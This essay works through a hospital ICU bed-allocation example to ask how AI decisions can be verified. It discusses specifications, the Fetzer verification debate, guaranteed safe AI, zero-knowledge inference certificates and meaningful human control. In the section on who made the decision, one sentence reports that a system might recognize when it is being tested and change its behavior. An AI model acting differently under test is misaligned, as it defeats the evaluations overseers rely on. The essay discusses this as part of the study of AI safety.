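A model can prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 because everyone agrees on what would make the answer right. Suppose instead that a hospital uses an AI system to allocate intensive care beds. Three beds are free tonight and five patients need one. The system estimates each patient's chance of surviving with a bed and without one:

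| Patient | Chance with a bed | Chance without | Gain from a bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Ben | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Cara | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| Dev | 95% | 80% | 15 points |
| Ella | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

The hospital's rule is to save as many lives as possible on average, so the system gives the beds to Ben, Cara and Ella. If the estimates are right, an average of three of the five patients will survive.

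Staff can check part of this decision as they would check a theorem, without knowing how the system reached it. Three patients got the three beds, so the allocation is within capacity. If Ben has an infection and the rules require an isolation room, staff can look up whether he got one. To confirm that no other choice would save more lives, they compare the smallest gain among the patients with beds, Ella's 35 points, with the largest among the others, Ann's 30. With 100 patients and 30 beds there would be about 3 × 10²⁵ possible choices, but the same comparison would still be enough.

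The arithmetic can't show that the forecasts are right. If Ann's chance of surviving without a bed is 54 percent, a bed would raise it by 36 points, and she should have been given Ella's bed. The arithmetic also can't show that the hospital is right to count lives. If survival would give Ann another fifty years and Ella another five, a bed gains Ann 15 years on average and Ella less than two, so a rule that maximized years of life would favor Ann.

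### The statement and the rule

A theorem has a fixed statement that anyone can read, and the people who checked Alpöge's proof relied on a statement that existed before the proof did. Many AI decisions currently have no comparable statement. A hospital might buy a system that ranks patients by "priority" without saying what priority means. But the hospital could publish its rule in advance, along with the information the system may use. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that engineers routinely write exact specifications for automated controllers, for example to keep a robot from colliding with anything.

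A published rule may still be inexact. Words like "need", "benefit" and "harm" have borderline cases, and Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete. The hospital could replace "benefit" with something it can measure, such as survival for thirty days. But then a patient who dies on day 31 counts as a success, and a system good at maximizing the measure may favor such patients. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a stand-in can match our judgments well in normal situations but diverge from them once a system optimizes for it.

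Sometimes there may be no right ranking. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses choices in which neither option is better, but the two are not equal either. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is the choice between a career in law and one as a clarinetist. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but for most people it wouldn't. Ann and Ella may be a similar case. Raising Ella's gain from 35 points to 36 would hardly end an argument between people who want to save lives and people who want to save years of life.

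So decisions often lack an exact rule for what counts as correct. But the hospital can adopt a rule without having to discover one. A committee could decide to count lives, or to hold a lottery whenever two patients' gains are within ten points of each other. Staff could make the lottery checkable by using the sealed-envelope method that lets people who distrust one another choose a random number. Anyone could then confirm that the hospital followed its rule, but this wouldn't settle whether the rule was a good one. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians about decision-support software, notes that deciding whose moral reasons matter means deciding which norms and values the software should follow. Mathematicians choose definitions too, but they could take a century to decide which solids Euler's formula covers, and a hospital can't wait that long.

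### From a program to a machine

A theorem, such as that the sum of two even numbers is even, is true regardless of what happens in the world, but a decision such as how to allocate hospital beds is good or bad because of facts about the patients.

In his 1988 paper *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can prove things by deduction about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program, which has physical effects when it runs on a machine. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". This contradicted the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, who had written that one could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text.

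Many computer scientists were outraged. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), a review of the dispute by the logician Barwise, includes the more thoughtful replies. Bevier, Smith and Young answered that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that denying the usefulness of such models means denying that physical science is possible. They also gave up the claim to mathematical certainty and described verification as a way to make highly accurate predictions about programs.

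Barwise agrees with Fetzer that a proof of correctness is about a mathematical model of the computer, and he uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a model with the thing it represents. But he doesn't think the gap between model and machine makes verification futile. All applied mathematics has the same kind of gap, and models of computers are better than most because people built the machines and understand them reasonably well.

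This is the right way to weigh Fetzer's argument when applying it to the hospital. Suppose someone proves that the allocation program never assigns more patients than there are free beds. A faulty memory chip could still make it do so, but this is unlikely, and running the program on a second machine would make it even less likely. A more likely problem is that a bed is broken and nobody has updated the database that gives the program the number of free beds. The forecasts are in a much worse position, because nobody designed Ann's lungs, and there is no model of them comparable to an engineer's model of a logic gate.

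### Guaranteed safe AI

The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, whose argument Ladkin discusses, claimed more broadly that every model has to ignore some things, so verification relates a program to a model of the problem and not to the problem itself. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and want AI developers to state the model openly. Their proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions would affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

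This applies the arrangement behind computer-checked proofs to actions. The AI is an untrusted prover, and the guarantee doesn't depend on how it was built or trained. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people need to understand only the verifier's code, which may be a few hundred lines long, and not the AI or the proof.

Two of their examples show where the difficulty lies. The specification for a data center that shares its computers among many customers is to allocate those computers efficiently under the business agreements, the law and security requirements. This resembles allocating beds to patients, except that contracts already settle what each customer is entitled to, while no contract ranks the patients' claims. Engineers also built the data center's equipment, whereas the world model for a medical diagnosis system has to include the environmental causes of disease and the human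 body, of which nobody has a complete model.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the system provably meets its specification according to the model, then it does so in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the hospital makes 20 allocations a day and ε is 1 percent, the bound is about 82 percent for a day but 24 percent for a week. If ε is 0.1 percent, the bound for a week is 87 percent. Somebody has to find ε by observing patients, because it can't be found by proof.

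Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal only moves the problem, because developers now have to convince us that the world model is accurate enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that biology has nothing like a complete set of rules for deducing what will happen.

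Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Suppose the model of the five patients specifies only that each estimated chance of survival is within four points of the truth, so each estimated gain is within eight. Ben's gain is then at least 42 points and Ann's is at most 38, so Ben is among the three who gain most. Dev's is at most 23, less than the lowest possible gain for Ben, Cara or Ella, so Dev is not among them. But the ranges for Ann, Cara and Ella overlap, and only two beds remain. A verifier could still prove that giving those beds to Cara and Ella loses at most 11 points of survival chance compared with the best choice. This guarantee is useful, but it doesn't help explain to Ann's family why she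 did not get a bed.

Ammann concedes that the approach suits problems where the science is solid, but is less suitable where individuals' actions matter and don't average out over large numbers. By the same reasoning, a hospital might get a good guarantee about how many beds it will need next month, but not about whether a particular patient will survive the night.

She also recommends watching the system while it runs and switching to a safer backup if events depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds replied that such monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if we really had a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee that holds only if the model is right gives people a good reason to keep testing the model. But he has a point about the word "guaranteed", since a patient who hears it is unlikely to consider that the guarantee depends on the model being right.

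More recent work tries to improve the models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn models with measurable errors and provable properties. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that predicting well is not enough, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. A forecast for Ann could be excellent for the symptoms in her file and still be misleading if the file is out of date.

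The idea may get fewer practical tests than its supporters had planned. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a program that Dalrymple used to direct. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency canceled a second round of funding for applications to physical systems and turned mainly to cybersecurity because AI was progressing so fast. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that this progress had outpaced his expectations. The change will produce less evidence that world models of physical systems work, though it is not evidence that they fail.

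### Who made the decision, and who can check it

A valid proof is valid even if its author is a liar, but decisions are often less independent of their source. It is true that 35 is greater than 30 no matter who says so, but our reasons for trusting the forecasts depend on where they came from. A vendor might have tested the system only on easy cases. Dalrymple and colleagues add that tests can hardly rule out a system that recognizes when it is being tested and changes its behavior. Motives can also matter to the decision itself. An administrator who gives Ben a bed in return for a bribe does wrong even if Ben had the strongest claim.

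The hospital can recover some of this independence by testing the system on its own past patients, whose records the vendor has never seen. This is like a verifier drawing a secret prime after the prover has committed to an answer. If the system makes serious mistakes in at least 1 percent of such cases, the chance of finding none in 300 random ones is below 5 percent. This figure holds whatever the vendor intended, provided the system can't detect the test. But it applies only to patients like those in the records, so the hospital has to test again if a new virus arrives.

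The vendor could also replace the system after the test. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how a company that sells access to a language model might quietly switch to a cheaper one, or return an answer that the advertised model never computed. At present only contracts discourage this. The remedy is a certificate like the ones Micali devised. The provider publishes a commitment to the model and sends each answer with a short proof that this model produced it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents such a system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and reports that the time to check a proof does not grow with the model. The system generates its challenges with a hash function, so its soundness depends on the assumption that the 2025 attack exploited.

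A certified output can still be wrong. The vendor could correctly certify that the approved model gave Ann a 60 percent chance without a bed when her real chance was 20 percent. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to what the hospital needs, because it lets an auditor confirm a model's score on a stated set of examples without seeing the model's parameters. A vendor could use such a method to prove its model's error rate on those examples. The hospital would still have to judge whether the examples resemble its own patients.

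Anyone can recheck a theorem, but outsiders can rarely recheck a decision about beds, because the records are private and a company owns the model. Much of this difference comes from current practice. With a zero-knowledge certificate, Ann's family could confirm that the approved model and the published rule produced the allocation, without seeing anyone else's records. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that people who rely on a proof must have good reason to think it is about the system actually in use, and that they may need to check it without seeing sensitive information.

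One part of the decision can never be rechecked. The hospital will find out whether Ann survives without a bed, but nobody will see what would have happened to her with one. A lottery for close cases would help here too. If chance decides which of many similar patients get beds, the hospital can compare the two groups and estimate the average gain from a bed, though it still won't know how much Ann would have gained.

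### Mistakes that no one can take back

Kempe's faulty proof stood for eleven years, and nobody had been hurt by the time Heawood corrected it. If Ann dies because of a bad forecast, a correction comes too late for her. Many AI decisions can't be corrected in time, though a system that schedules routine operations can usually move an appointment if somebody spots a mistake. Mathematical errors can also cause harm, since people rely on theorems about cryptographic software as soon as they install it.

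The strongest reply is to make more decisions reversible. In her answer to critics, Ammann describes a design in which the verifier only has to show that, after the next step or two, a simpler and more cautious backup could still bring the system back to safety. It doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is always safe. A hospital might similarly reassess every patient after six hours and keep one bed in reserve. But when resources are scarce, keeping a decision reversible for some patients can do permanent harm to others. Tonight, a reserve bed would leave Ella without one, which would lower her chance of survival by 35 percentage points, by the system's own estimate.

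### What must the person who vouches know?

Somebody at the hospital has to answer for the allocation, say the head of intensive care, Dr. Moss. She can't follow how the system arrived at its estimates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give two conditions for human control over a system like this. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system

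- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions toward them because of those effects.

Suppose Dr. Moss knows the hospital's rule, how staff check each allocation against it, and that reviewers found serious mistakes in 5 percent of past allocations. Is this enough?

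There is a good case that knowing a system's error rate satisfies the tracing condition, because the condition is about what a system can do and what effects it has, and an error rate is information about both. Kozlovski says the framework is deliberately vague about whether someone must know a system's inner logic or only how it typically behaves, so that people can adapt it to different settings. He also quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that being able to explain an algorithm is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing gaps in responsibility. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts tracing to science by requiring understanding according to each discipline's own standards. In medicine, those standards let doctors prescribe a drug because it did well in trials, even if nobody yet knows how it works.

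In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) go further and recommend that experts certify AI systems by testing their outputs. People usually explain an opaque model by building a simpler one that approximates it. If the simpler model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be opaque, so the simpler model must leave something out or get something wrong. Dr. Moss might therefore be better off with a reliable error rate than with a plausible story about why Ann scored 60 percent.

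In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) imagine a doctor who consults an AI about a puzzling patient. The model scores 95 percent on a test of diagnosis, but the doctor needs to know whether to trust it about this patient. She could look up how it did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, and that is what she is asking the model. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know something about how the model produces its answers.

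Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background. It made no mistakes on similar photographs, but it would have called any husky in the snow a wolf.

Dr. Moss may also be unable to fully explain a decision to a patient. Kozlovski discusses a case from Baum and colleagues in which a manager named Herbert rejects an applicant named April on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. He can explain why he followed the advice but not why the system gave it, so he does little more than pass it on. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise calls for sentencing software to give reasons for its recommendations, since a judge who doesn't know what a recommendation is based on can't tell whether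 it is valid.

A single error rate does seem to be too little information. Suppose reviewers checked 1,000 allocations and found 20 serious mistakes among 900 ordinary patients and 30 among 100 unusual ones. The overall error rate is 5 percent, but the rate is about 2 percent for ordinary patients and 30 percent for unusual ones. If Dr. Moss knows the rate for each group and can recognize an unusual patient, she understands much better what the system can do. If she can't tell which group a patient belongs to, Queloz and Beckmann's objection still applies, and she should not rely on either group's rate.

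A requirement to understand the inner logic, on the other hand, may be one that nobody can meet. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that some systems are opaque in principle, to their developers as well as their users. If so, on the strict reading of tracing, no one could vouch for what these systems decide, and hospitals should not use them to allocate beds. Some people will accept that conclusion, but if a system saved more lives than doctors do without it, not using it would mean more deaths.

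Doctors' brains are opaque too, of course, and hospitals still let doctors decide. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, replies that people who delegate to other people can rely on arrangements that AI systems lack. A colleague can lose a license, and will often say "I don't know", whereas current AI systems sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. Dykstra lists six conditions that make a partial understanding accountable. For the hospital, they might come to this:

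- The hospital states which patients and circumstances the system is for.
- Other people can inspect the test results.
- A named person is responsible.
- Staff know which kinds of patients nobody has tested it on.
- Someone can overrule it in time to matter.
- The hospital repeats the tests when the system or its patients change.

Knowing the specification, the check and the error rate covers the first two at most. Tracing is also stricter than mathematical practice because it requires a named person, whereas mathematicians can vouch for a theorem jointly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want both kinds of understanding in one person. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Together the two groups have both kinds of understanding, but no single person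 does, so the condition isn't met. The same would happen at the hospital if the vendor's engineers knew about the 30 percent and Dr. Moss had heard only about the 5 percent.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that building systems with a morally acceptable level of risk should matter more than finding someone to blame when they do harm. If Dr. Moss knows both figures, can overrule the system and accepts that she must answer for the result, she can vouch that the hospital kept to its published rule and that the system's forecasts are wrong about as often as she says. But if Ann's family ask why the system gave Ann a 60 percent chance without a bed, she cannot tell them, and they may reasonably feel that this was the question that mattered.
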